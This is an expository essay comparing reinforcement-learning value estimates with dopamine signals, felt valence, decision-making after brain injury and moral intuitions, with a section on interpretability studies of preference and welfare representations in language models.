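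The dispute matters less for stored values than it may appear. An animal that looks backward for causes still predicts reward, though it may calculate the prediction from stored associations when needed.

### Dopamine signals without value

Some dopamine signals do not track reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to one side when they heard mostly high tones and to the other when they heard mostly low ones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear end, rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site. It did not respond to the sounds or to whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

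The team argues that this signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly it predicted that action. In a simple version, the brain stores a habit strength h for each action in each situation and updates it when the animal takes the action:

h ← h + α(1 − h)

If h starts at 0.5 and α is 0.1, the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.06 after 20 repetitions, regardless of the reward. As expected, the dopamine response shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Artificially triggering dopamine release in the tail during a choice made mice more likely to repeat that choice. The same stimulation in the lower striatum had no reliable effect.

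A mouse that learned only this way would strengthen whatever it happened to do first, even if it was wrong. The team's models could learn the task only when a second system learned from reward. In mice doing the task, dopamine in the lower striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. The results suggest that mice first learn the right action from reward, and repetition then turns it into a habit that doesn't depend on value.

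Dopamine can also support learning about events that have no value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine tracked errors in rats' predictions of neutral cues, before any reward was involved. *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) reported that when a cue came just after a reward, suppressing dopamine neurons at that moment prevented the animals from learning the connection. They suggest that dopamine is a general teaching signal. If so, a dopamine response that looks like a prediction error is not by itself evidence of a prediction of reward.

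### The rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested what a learned cue makes an animal want. They inserted a metal lever into a rat's cage, accompanied by a distinctive sound, and then squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third came before nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

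The researchers then gave 12 rats drugs that imitate the brain's signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they sniffed and nibbled it. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. When their sodium levels returned to normal, the attraction largely disappeared.

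A single stored value can't produce this. Training gave the salt lever a negative value, and the rats had no new experience that could have changed it. Making the body's state part of the agent's state doesn't help, because the rats had never encountered the lever while short of sodium and had only unpleasant experience to generalize from. Multiplying the stored value by the strength of the rat's need doesn't help either, because the result is still negative.

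*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* therefore adds the logarithm of a factor κ (kappa), which depends on the animal's state, to the learned value. If the learned value is −2, it stays at −2 when κ = 1 and rises to about +1 when κ = 20. But the boost must be specific to salt, because the lever that predicted nothing did not become attractive, so the brain must have kept some record of what each lever predicted. The standard account of prediction errors, described in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, instead assigns each cue only a quantity of value.

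In a model-based account, the lever brings to mind the taste of salt, and the brain evaluates that taste according to the body's present needs. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) points out that an ordinary planner would fail here too. It could predict the salt, but it would have to rely on a remembered value, and the rat had always found very salty water disgusting. The rat's brain has to calculate a new value for a taste the rat has never enjoyed, presumably using mechanisms that evolved to regulate sodium.

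The brain could do this without planning ahead if it stored a separate prediction for each kind of reward. *Reward Bases* proposes that animals learn these predictions and weight each one by current need. Suppose the brain predicts 1 unit of salt and 0 units of sugar from the lever. *Neural Networks With Motivation* gives salt a weight of −1 in normal conditions and +1 during a deficiency, so the lever's total value changes from −1 to +1 at once. TD learning could produce the separate predictions. The experiment therefore rules out a single fixed value for each cue, but not stored predictions in general.

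Rats are less flexible when they have to act to get the salt. Robinson and Berridge note earlier experiments in which rats learned an action that produced salt. When these rats first became sodium deficient, they did not pursue the salt until they had tasted it again in that state. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* begins with this apparent contradiction. One explanation is that the brain immediately recalculates how attractive a cue is, but chooses deliberate actions based on how good their results were in the past. If so, a theory of human evaluation has to specify which of these two processes it describes.

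### Does the brain use one scale of value?

An agent that adds up rewards needs them all on one scale. Many neuroscientists and economists think the brain has such a scale, called a common currency, which lets a person compare food with money or rest.

In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues more broadly that the mind continually assesses things as better or worse and uses these assessments to select what to see, remember and do. In one kind of experiment, each eye sees a different image, and the viewer's experience alternates between the two. People tend to see an image more if it has been linked to reward, and less if it has been linked to punishment. Haas also predicts that damage to the brain's reward system should impair many kinds of selection. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages that system, do tend to have trouble remembering to carry out their intentions.

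Haas's thesis allows for some mental processes that don't depend on valuation, but Haas says that a meaningful number of clear exceptions would disprove it. Greenstreet's action signal is a possible exception, although the habits it strengthens seem to begin with reward. But evidence that reward influences selection does not show that the brain uses a stored value, because reward could have trained a tendency to attend to certain images, as it trains the actor in an actor-critic agent.

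In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026), the philosopher Sripada defends a related view, valuationism, which gives value a central place in how people decide and act. The paper answers three objections: that some routes to action bypass value, that different psychological systems don't share a scale, and that context changes people's choices in ways that look irrational. It distinguishes a currency used in making decisions from one used in learning, so a habit that bypasses value when it runs might still have been trained by value, as a PPO policy is. It also distinguishes a scale for comparing options from a higher-level scale that could help settle competition between systems. These distinctions make the view easier to defend but also compatible with more results. In particular, a currency used only in learning would not provide the stored values that guide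 choice.

*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) argues that the brain does not normally represent value on a common scale. Value here means the worth of a single item, which corresponds to reward in reinforcement learning rather than to expected return. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, contains neurons whose activity correlates with how much an animal wants something. But in the first study to report this, neurons responded strongly to an option when the alternative was worse and weakly to the same option when the alternative was better, so they could have been signaling which option the animal preferred.

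People's choices can also depend on how an option compared with the one it was learned alongside. Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When people later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to pick the losing option. For example, if the winning options gain 1 on 75% and 25% of trials, and the losing options lose 1 on 75% and 25%, people would tend to choose an average loss of 0.25 over an average gain of 0.25.

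| Option | Value | Average value of its pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better winner | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Worse winner | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Better loser | −0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Worse loser | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A person who stored the values would choose the better loser, while one who stored the differences would choose the worse winner. Hayden and Niv take the result as evidence that people learn a policy directly. However, the differences are advantages, and a learner needs an estimate of the pair's average value to calculate them. The result is therefore evidence against a stored value for each option, but not against a critic that estimates this average.

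Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that everyday choices often involve values that share no common scale. Suppose a university is comparing two job candidates. The first has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the second has a citation score of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. Without a scale that covers both research and teaching, there is no fact about whether 22 more citation points outweigh 3 fewer teaching points, so the selectors can't choose the better candidate overall.

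People could still rank the candidates on each quality and combine the rankings. Walasek and Brown note that such methods lead to inconsistency, by a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose the ranking of three candidates, from best to worst, is A, B, C on research; B, C, A on teaching; and C, A, B on administration. A selector who prefers whoever ranks higher on more qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single utility can represent these preferences, because they are circular.

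Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove no universal scale exists, but they argue that inconsistent choices are less puzzling if there isn't one. However, noise, or values that shift with context, can also make choices inconsistent. Even if Walasek and Brown are right, a person could still learn to predict research success and teaching success separately, as the rats may have done with salt and sugar. The person would just have no fixed rate of exchange between the two predictions.

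### Why learning a policy still requires values

Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain may learn policies directly, without values. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, seem to offer a way. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these methods need values for learning, even if they don't need them for acting. The standard formula for improving a policy is

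∇J = E[Q(s, a)∇log π(a|s)]

J is the policy's expected return, and ∇ again gives how much a quantity changes with each weight. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to its Q-value. The simplest method, REINFORCE, stores no estimate of Q and instead uses the return that followed the action as a sample of Q.

The agent can't use the immediate reward for this, because at A and B in the corridor that reward is 0 whichever way the agent steps.

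Fox and Loewenstein think researchers have overlooked this because so many experiments use bandit tasks, in which a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options and gets an immediate reward. Each choice is a complete episode, so the expected reward of an action is also its value. In these tasks, a model that seems to learn from reward without using values is therefore learning from values too.

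Their argument shows that learning to maximize return requires some evaluation of actions, but not that the brain stores that evaluation. They call the values in REINFORCE "volatile" because the agent uses each return once and then discards it, and they note that some variants only keep traces of recent actions and never represent value directly. A REINFORCE agent doesn't have a learned value function by the definition used for that term. But it has to remember what it did until the reward arrives, whereas a TD agent can learn at every step. That is a practical reason to store predictions for an animal whose rewards come hours after the actions that led to them.

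Fox and Loewenstein also question whether value in the standard sense exists for animals. The Bellman equation assumes a Markov state, a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, and researchers have challenged each assumption for people and animals. If these assumptions fail, a brain might still predict something about future reward, but it would not be the expected return. Fox and Loewenstein would rather find out what the brain predicts than argue over whether it represents value in the classical sense.

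### Telling stored values from action tendencies

Hayden and Niv describe how an actor can lose information that a table of values would keep. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor may learn strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. If an experimenter then offers only the first two actions, an animal with stored values should take the second at once, while one with only action tendencies might have to learn again.

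They also propose two tests of whether neurons represent worth on a common scale. In the first, the experimenter teaches a monkey that one picture means 0.05 ml of juice and another means 0.10 ml, then presents two 0.05 ml offers together for the first time. In the second, the experimenter changes the monkey's preference without changing the reward, for example by showing it one picture more often.

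| Test | Stored values | Learned action tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Offer only the two worst of four familiar actions | The animal picks the better one at once | The animal may have no preference |
| Combine two 0.05 ml offers for the first time | Neurons respond as they do to 0.10 ml | Neurons have no reason to match |
| Change preference but not reward | Activity stays the same | Activity follows the preference |

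Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run the second test. Earlier studies had decoded the size of an offer from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, but they used only four sizes, so the neurons could have been responding to which familiar offer appeared instead of to its size. Existing results on the third test favor preference, because activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes when experimenters alter people's preferences in this way.

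None of these tests shows whether the brain uses values only while learning or also when choosing. To find out, researchers would need to silence the neurons that seem to carry values, either during training or only when a trained animal chooses, in a task with several steps before the reward. If silencing them prevented learning but didn't affect a trained animal's choices, its brain would be using values as PPO uses a critic, only during training. If the trained animal also began to choose badly, but could still see, move and remember the task, that would be evidence that stored values guide its choices. Greenstreet and colleagues made a similar comparison in the tail of the striatum. A drug that blocks changes in connections there impaired learning but did not affect mice that already knew the task, whereas shutting the region down impaired trained mice too.

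## Comparing value estimates with feelings of good and bad

Neuroscientists could show that stored values guide a person's choices without showing that the person feels them. When an idea appeals to someone, or a toothache feels awful, the feeling might be a value estimate, but it might also be a reward, a prediction error or something else. Value estimates have six features that we can look for in a feeling:

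- Learned from outcomes: experience changes it. The corridor agent's estimate for B starts at 0 and ends near 0.9.
- Available before the outcome: it arises when the person meets or imagines a situation, before the result is known.
- Forward-looking: it depends on delayed consequences. B has a high value even though the next step pays nothing.
- On a single scale: the person can use it to compare any two things.
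- Able to steer choice: changing it changes what the person does.
- Wrong in the same ways: it misjudges unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones, lags behind when the world changes, and stays wrong about options the person never tries.

Passing one or two of these tests means little, because other signals pass some of them. Reward is on a single scale, but the agent doesn't learn it. A TD error fades as the outcome becomes predictable. An action tendency influences choice but doesn't predict anything. A PPO critic is an exception to the fifth test, because it is a learned value function but deleting it after training doesn't change the model's behavior.

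### A signal that keeps or discards thoughts

Steven Byrnes has explained in detail how feelings of good and bad could come from something like a learned value function. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* uses "valence" for how motivating a thought is, and proposes that the brain computes it as a single number. Suppose a person thinks "I could open the window." If the thought's valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and the person probably gets up and opens the window. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and picks another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that swims straight ahead while things go well and otherwise turns in a random direction.

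Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, distinguishes the valence guess from the actual valence. The guess is an estimate, learned from experience, of the actual valence about to follow. Innate drives, which are genetically specified circuits, can override the guess. For example, they can make pain bad and eating while hungry good. When no drive overrides the guess, it becomes the actual valence.

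Suppose a person guesses a valence of +3 for a new dish, but the first bite burns their tongue and a drive sets the actual valence at −5. With a step size of 0.1, the guess falls to 3 + 0.1 × (−5 − 3) = 2.2. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning rule is related to TD learning, so valence also spreads backward. For example, opening an app becomes appealing if it often leads to a pleasing notification. Valence can also spread between two thoughts without any outside event. A person who keeps switching between "I'm keeping my New Year's resolution" and "the gym is loud and cold" may find the resolution less appealing and the noise less off-putting.

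Byrnes proposes that the guess is roughly a weighted sum over the parts of a thought, much like the score in Samuel's checkers program. The weights depend on what the person is paying attention to. Suppose a person thinks about going to the gym, and keeping a resolution has a valence of +4 while the loud, cold room has −3. If the resolution gets 80% of the person's attention, the thought has a valence of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, and the person goes. If the room gets 80%, it is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.6, and the person stays home. In this account, valence belongs to the thought about the gym rather than to the gym itself.

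Some thoughts don't seem to add up this way. People enjoy imagining the defeat of an enemy they hate, even though the enemy is part of the thought. In a passage rewritten in June 2026, Byrnes answers that an innate social drive overrides the guess here. Someone who likes the idea of avoiding traffic may instead be picturing a clear road. Byrnes is unsure of the details. The appeal to an innate drive makes the weighted sum hard to test, because a supporter could attribute any exception to a drive that nobody has identified yet.

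According to Byrnes, snap judgments of good and bad are built from a signal called valence. The valence of a plan is a quick judgment about whether to carry it out, and the valence of an imagined future is a quick judgment about whether it would be good. Careful reflection consists of more thoughts, each with its own snap judgment. These judgments can conflict in a way that a single stored value for each action would not allow. For example, a smoker can find the thought of a cigarette appealing and the thought of wanting cigarettes repellent, and what the smoker does depends on which thought is in mind.

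Byrnes adds two caveats. First, valence is "a kind of funny mixture" of value function and reward function. Like a value function, it is forward-looking, so the idea of walking to get candy can be appealing because of the candy. But innate drives can also dictate it, as a reward function would. Second, valence in this sense is different from pleasure, which Byrnes thinks is a separate signal in a different part of the brain. A person who climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater may find the climb unpleasant but still be motivated by the thought of getting the sweater.

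Byrnes designed the valence guess to pass the first five tests, so passing them is not evidence that it exists. Byrnes says it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. On this view, if someone acts despite dread, some other part of the thought must have been motivating enough, so no behavior could show that valence fails to steer choice. Evidence can, however, test the claim that the brain has one signal with these properties.

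Even as a design, valence differs from a standard value function. A TD agent adds a reward to its estimate of what comes next. In Byrnes's account, an innate drive instead replaces the valence guess, so the guess need not equal an expected sum of rewards. Zero also matters more for valence. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 10 when γ = 0.9 but doesn't change which action is best, so an agent can't use the sign of a value to decide whether to keep a plan. It can use the sign of an advantage, which is positive only when an action is better than average for that state. Byrnes's signal resembles an estimate of how much better the current thought is than whatever would replace it.

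Byrnes's account predicts that a person with a strong valence for a concept as broad as "religion" will misjudge particular things that fall under it, such as old rituals or a souvenir of the Pope. The chess program with two features made the same kind of error when a loss with an exposed king led it to undervalue positions with a safe king.

### What people feel while they learn

Psychologists usually use "valence" for how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and they can measure it by asking people. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, had 101 people choose repeatedly between two images. Each choice won or lost up to $5, and participants also saw what the other image would have paid. On some trials they rated their feelings after choosing but before seeing the result, and on others after seeing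 it.

The team compared three theories of how good an outcome feels. It might depend on the reward, on the reward minus what the person expected, or on the reward minus what the other choice would have paid. The theories can disagree sharply about the same $2:

| | Reward | Reward minus expectation | Reward minus the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected $1, won $2, other image paid $4 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
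| Expected $4, won $2, other image lost $1 | +2 | −2 | +3 |

The ratings made before the result are the most direct test of whether feelings are value estimates. If feelings are value estimates, people should feel better the more they expect to win from the image they chose. In the other two theories, feelings depend on that expectation minus either what the person expects from a typical trial or what they expect from the image they rejected.

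A mixture of all three theories fitted the ratings better than any one of them did. The team's model explained 29% of the variation in ratings given before the result and 44% in those given after it. Feelings therefore partly reflect expected reward, but they also reflect prediction errors and something like regret.

They also contain the past. In the model that fitted best, the effect of each trial fades over later trials, so a rating has the form

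rating = e₀ + d·e₁ + d²·e₂ + …

Here e₀ is the effect of the current trial, e₁ is the effect of the one before, and d is a number between 0 and 1. This looks like the formula for the return, but it adds up past events rather than future rewards, giving older events less weight.

In three tasks, participants also preferred options that had led to better feelings, beyond the effect of the money they had won. Feelings therefore acted partly as rewards that people learned to seek. An early version of the study was titled *Affective Valence Represents Value During Reinforcement Learning*. The published title describes only a relationship, which fits the mixed results better.

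Other researchers defend a single cause. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* proposes that emotions signal a need to update values, which would make them more like TD errors than like values. Parr and colleagues point out that the theories make overlapping predictions, so another theory can often explain the usual evidence for one. In *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people learning how others would behave. They found one signal for errors in predicting reward and another for errors in predicting one's own feelings. If people predict their feelings separately, a feeling can't simply be the error in a reward prediction.

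None of this tests whether feelings predict distant rewards. Parr's first task was a bandit task, where expected immediate reward and value are the same. A task with several steps before the payment could separate the two.

### The man who took hours to choose a restaurant

In the interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever supported his comparison of emotions to a value function by recalling a case he had read about, in which a man lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution hardcoded how emotions affect the human value function. He thought emotions still work in a world very different from the one they evolved in because they are simple. He gave hunger, if it counts as an emotion, as an exception, since it now misleads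 people surrounded by food.

A feeling that evolution fixed would fail the first test, unless we count evolution as the learner. Hunger also seems to be wrong in a way that a purely learned forecast would not be, because years of plentiful food should have corrected such a forecast. Hunger makes more sense as part of the reward function, which evolution set for a world where food was scarce. Emotions could still act on learned values, as Byrnes's innate drives do, without being learned values themselves.

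Sutskever was probably remembering EVR, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. When EVR was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumor, and the operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible before the surgery. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* recounts that EVR, who had been a successful accountant, afterward divorced twice in two years, drifted between jobs and went bankrupt in a venture with a dubious partner. He could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. His IQ was still above 130, according to *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*.

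Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* describes a very similar patient, "Elliot", who is probably the same man. According to *Antonio Damasio’s Descartes’ Error* in Psychiatric Times, Elliot's case launched Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. The hypothesis is that bodily responses learned from past outcomes mark options as good or bad and so help a person choose. Without these responses, Elliot's decision-making landscape was "hopelessly flat", in Damasio's words (quoted in lecture notes titled *Descartes Error*).

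Nearly equal values would explain the hours of indecision, because comparing them wouldn't help in choosing a restaurant. They explain the bankruptcy less well, because an agent that can't tell its options apart should choose at random and sometimes choose well.

Damasio's group studied such decisions with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players draw from four decks without knowing what is in them:

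| Decks | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Total for ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually moved to C and D as the game went on. EVR and patients with similar damage kept returning to A and B.

A simple value learner would do what the healthy players did. Suppose deck B pays $100 eight times in a row, and the ninth card wins $100 but loses $1,250. With a step size of 0.1, the learner's estimate for B climbs to about 57 and then drops to about −64. The patients' choices alone don't show whether they failed to learn that A and B were bad, or learned it and failed to use it.

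Critics offer explanations that do not involve feelings. Decks A and B look better at first, so players have to reverse an early preference, which patients may find difficult. When researchers reordered the cards so that the large losses came early, patients with this kind of damage chose about as well as healthy people. Healthy players can often say which decks are better, so they may be choosing by conscious reasoning rather than a bodily signal.

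Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does not always lead to bad decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* compared 33 healthy people with 16 patients who had damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one rare patient with damage on both sides. It found less bias and more rational choices after ventromedial damage. The effect of losing this region seems to depend on the kind of decision.

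The cases also can't show that losing emotion harmed EVR's choices. Brain injuries seldom impair either emotion or thought while leaving the other fully intact. Damasio considered whether Elliot had a subtle defect in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A person who keeps forgetting the merits of the first restaurant while considering the third could also take two hours to choose. IQ tests might miss such a defect because they set clear problems with clear rules.

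If we set these doubts aside, the cases are mainly evidence about whether feelings guide choice. EVR had made good decisions for decades before his injury. A trained policy would keep working without its critic, so his decline would suggest that he had been using his values to choose. It would not show whether those values predicted future reward.

### Does a bad feeling describe or command?

Philosophers also disagree about what pleasant and unpleasant feelings do. Evaluativists hold that such feelings represent things as good or bad, while imperativists hold that they function as commands. On the imperativist view, these feelings differ from value estimates, which can be inaccurate in a way that commands can't.

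A description such as "Ben is closing the door" is true or false. A command such as "Ben, close the door!" is neither, though Ben can obey or disobey it. Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, argue that a pleasant experience commands "More of me!" and an unpleasant one commands "Less of me!" Their main reason is that unpleasantness motivates people by itself, as commands are meant to and descriptions don't. A person who sees an apple reaches for it only if they want an apple, but a person with a toothache wants it to stop without needing any further desire.

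They direct the command at the experience because an earlier theory, on which pain commands a person to deal with bodily damage, doesn't explain why pain is unpleasant. An itch can command "Scratch!" and hunger can command "Eat!", but neither always feels bad, so something other than this kind of command has to explain the unpleasantness.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends evaluativism, the view that valence represents adaptive value, or roughly how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction. Evolution fixed the value of some things, such as food and injury, and people learn the value of other things that predict these. For example, someone who eats chicken salad and then vomits all night may be unable to face it for weeks, because the brain has identified the salad as the likely cause.

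Carruthers argues that representing value is enough to explain this learning. Suppose someone expects an apple to be good to degree 5, and it turns out to be good to degree 7. The error is 2, so with a step size of 0.1 the stored value rises to 5.2. An imperativist can add that the person expected a command of strength 5 and felt one of strength 7, but the commands add nothing to the explanation.

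Evaluativism therefore fits a value estimate better. In the apple example, however, the pleasure of eating the apple corresponds to reward, and the stored expectation corresponds to value. Even if Carruthers is right, some feelings of good and bad are outcomes that the brain learns from. The best candidates for value estimates are the feelings people have when they imagine the results of a choice. Carruthers thinks these feelings are central to decisions, since people picture their options and usually choose the one that feels best overall.

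If Barlassina and Hayward are right, feelings are closer to the signal that trains an actor. A positive TD error makes an action more likely, which is a little like the command "More of this!" But an actor-critic agent has both kinds of signal. Carruthers considers a compromise in which valence is both a description and a command, but rejects it because nothing in the science seems to require the command.

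Carruthers thinks the brain evidence also favors evaluativism. Signals of valence appear mainly in areas such as the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, rather than in the regions that plan movement or maintain goals, where a command to act should appear. His argument depends on the orbitofrontal cortex representing value, which Hayden and Niv dispute.

Another of Carruthers's arguments is also a problem for value estimates. People stare at a gruesome accident even though it feels horrible. If the feeling were a command to have less of that feeling, they should look away. An agent that chose where to look by comparing values would also look away from a scene with a low value, unless looking had some other benefit. Carruthers answers that bad things attract attention because they are important to know about. Valence would then be used both to compare prospects and to direct attention,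 and its effect on attention would depend on how strong it is, not on whether it is positive or negative. A standard agent uses its value function only to compare prospects.

Carruthers gives a mixed answer on whether valence has a single scale. Largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence, so they are two quantities rather than two ends of one scale, but people can still compare them and trade one against the other. An agent could likewise learn to predict its rewards and punishments separately. For a fixed policy, subtracting the predicted punishment from the predicted reward gives exactly the value it would have learned from the combined reward.

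### Could a value network feel good or bad?

If some feelings are like value estimates, the reverse might also be true. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what a system would need, apart from consciousness, to have experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin sets aside the dispute between evaluativists and imperativists because both sides could agree on what such an experience has to do.

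Butlin proposes that the state has to meet two conditions. The input condition is that it tracks how good or bad something is. The output condition is that it motivates an action that treats that thing as good or bad, such as seeking it, avoiding it or learning to repeat it. When a rat turns left at a junction out of habit, the state behind the turn doesn't meet the output condition, because turning left is not a way of treating the junction as good or bad. Butlin suggests, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thinking instead of directly causing an action.

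AlphaGo's value network may meet these conditions. It evaluates positions the program might reach, and each evaluation makes the program more or less likely to choose moves that lead there. The search combines these evaluations with other numbers before the program chooses a move. All this happens during play, without any reward or learning.

Butlin sees the outputs of DQN, the Atari-playing system, as different, even though they are also learned values. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so these outputs come at the end of its evaluation and are more like feelings of being motivated to act, which are not the same as feeling good or bad. This matches Byrnes's caveat that the signal that keeps or discards a plan needn't be pleasant.

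Two systems can therefore pass the tests for a value estimate equally well and still differ in what their estimates resemble, because the resemblance depends on how a system uses its estimates as well as on their content. If DQN's Q-values fed into a search that compared several futures, they might meet Butlin's conditions with the same numbers.

In many systems, reward itself is a weaker candidate for a feeling of good or bad. When a simple network trains without a model of the world, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, so it changes the weights but doesn't affect that processing. Past rewards can affect processing in a network that can use them, like the one that learned to switch levers.

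One objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a machine, because only living things that maintain themselves have interests. Butlin replies that animals have good and bad experiences about events outside their bodies, such as those connected with reproduction, and that a machine could copy the internal processes behind these experiences. This reply holds only if experience depends on those processes alone. Butlin treats consciousness as a further condition, so AlphaGo's evaluations and DQN's outputs don't show whether anything feels good or bad to either system.

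### Evaluation inside language models

Language models don't usually run with a critic, but they may represent good and bad in other ways. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for such a representation in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a study that Butlin supervised. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks, recorded which one it carried out, and gave each task the score that best explained the choices. They then looked for a weighted sum of the model's internal activity that predicted the scores. They call the weights the preference vector.

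On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. To test whether the vector merely recognized topics the model tends to choose, the team gave Gemma harmful tasks and matched harmless ones, first in its usual role as an assistant and then with instructions to play an evil character. For comparison, they trained the same kind of predictor on a separate model that only encodes the meaning of text.

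| Score of harmful tasks minus score of harmless ones | Assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

When the character's preferences reversed, only the preference vector's ranking reversed too. The researchers also changed Gemma's internal activity by adding the vector while the model read one task and subtracting it while it read the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task they added the vector to. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

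The preference vector is available before the model starts a task and puts tasks on a single scale. It steers choice in Gemma, but the same method did not steer Qwen. In both models the vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may track something broader than which tasks the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues fitted it to choices, which makes it closer to a utility than to an expected return, and they did not show that it forecasts future reward. They do not claim that the models have experiences.

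It is also unclear whose evaluation the vector represents. The team trained it on the assistant, but it also predicted the evil character's preferences to some extent (a correlation of 0.24), even though those preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's. Different characters in the same model seem to share part of the evaluation mechanism. There was almost no such sharing between the standard Qwen and a version that the team had trained, rather than instructed, to be a sadist.

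*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) examined how reward affects such representations. The researchers trained models to navigate mazes in which neutral symbols carried rewards and punishments. They then extracted one pattern of activity for rewarded paths and another for punished ones, and found that the two were nearly opposite. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more doubt, refuse more often and keep going back over their work.

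The patterns had the same effects in models that had never trained on the mazes. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning used an existing estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. Most of the effects also appeared when they replaced reinforcement learning with training on examples. The representation may resemble a value estimate in content, but the models did not first learn it from the maze rewards. They probably acquired it from human writing, which is full of descriptions of success and failure.

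Models also appear to represent emotions. Gilg and colleagues cite work that found 171 patterns for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect what the model writes. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) measured how good or bad things are for a model in several independent ways, and the measures agreed more closely in larger models. It also reports a zero point between good and bad, and that models tried to end bad experiences when they could. Models might have learned to do this from human writing about how people with feelings behave, so this behavior doesn't show that they are estimating future reward.

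Researchers could test that more directly by reading the preference vector or the welfare pattern partway through a long task and comparing it with the average reward across rollouts from that point. VinePPO tested critics with rollouts in the same way.

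## Comparing value estimates with moral intuitions

A moral intuition is a quick judgment that an act is right or wrong, made without working through the reasons. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) and *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) propose that some moral intuitions are stored action values, like the Q-values of a model-free agent. People learn a negative value for acts such as hitting because those acts have usually led to tears, anger and punishment. The value includes no record of what made the act bad, so it stays negative even when the act would do good.

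Rats show similar persistence. In one experiment, researchers taught rats to press a lever for food, fed them until they lost interest in food, and then put them back by the lever. The rats kept pressing it under some conditions but stopped, as a planner would, under others. Cushman concludes that rats and people both have two ways of choosing.

### The footbridge and the switch

Two imaginary cases have dominated research on this question. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, killing him. Most people approve of flipping the switch, but only about 10% approve of pushing the man.

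Suppose a person has a stored value of −10 for pushing someone and 0 for flipping a switch or doing nothing, and counts each death as −1. Crockett suggests that the brain adds the values from its different systems.

| Choice | Stored value | Deaths counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge: push | −10 | −1 | −11 |
| Footbridge: do nothing | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Switch: flip | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Switch: do nothing | 0 | −5 | −5 |

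The stored value forbids pushing, while counting deaths favors it. In the switch case, nothing opposes the count.

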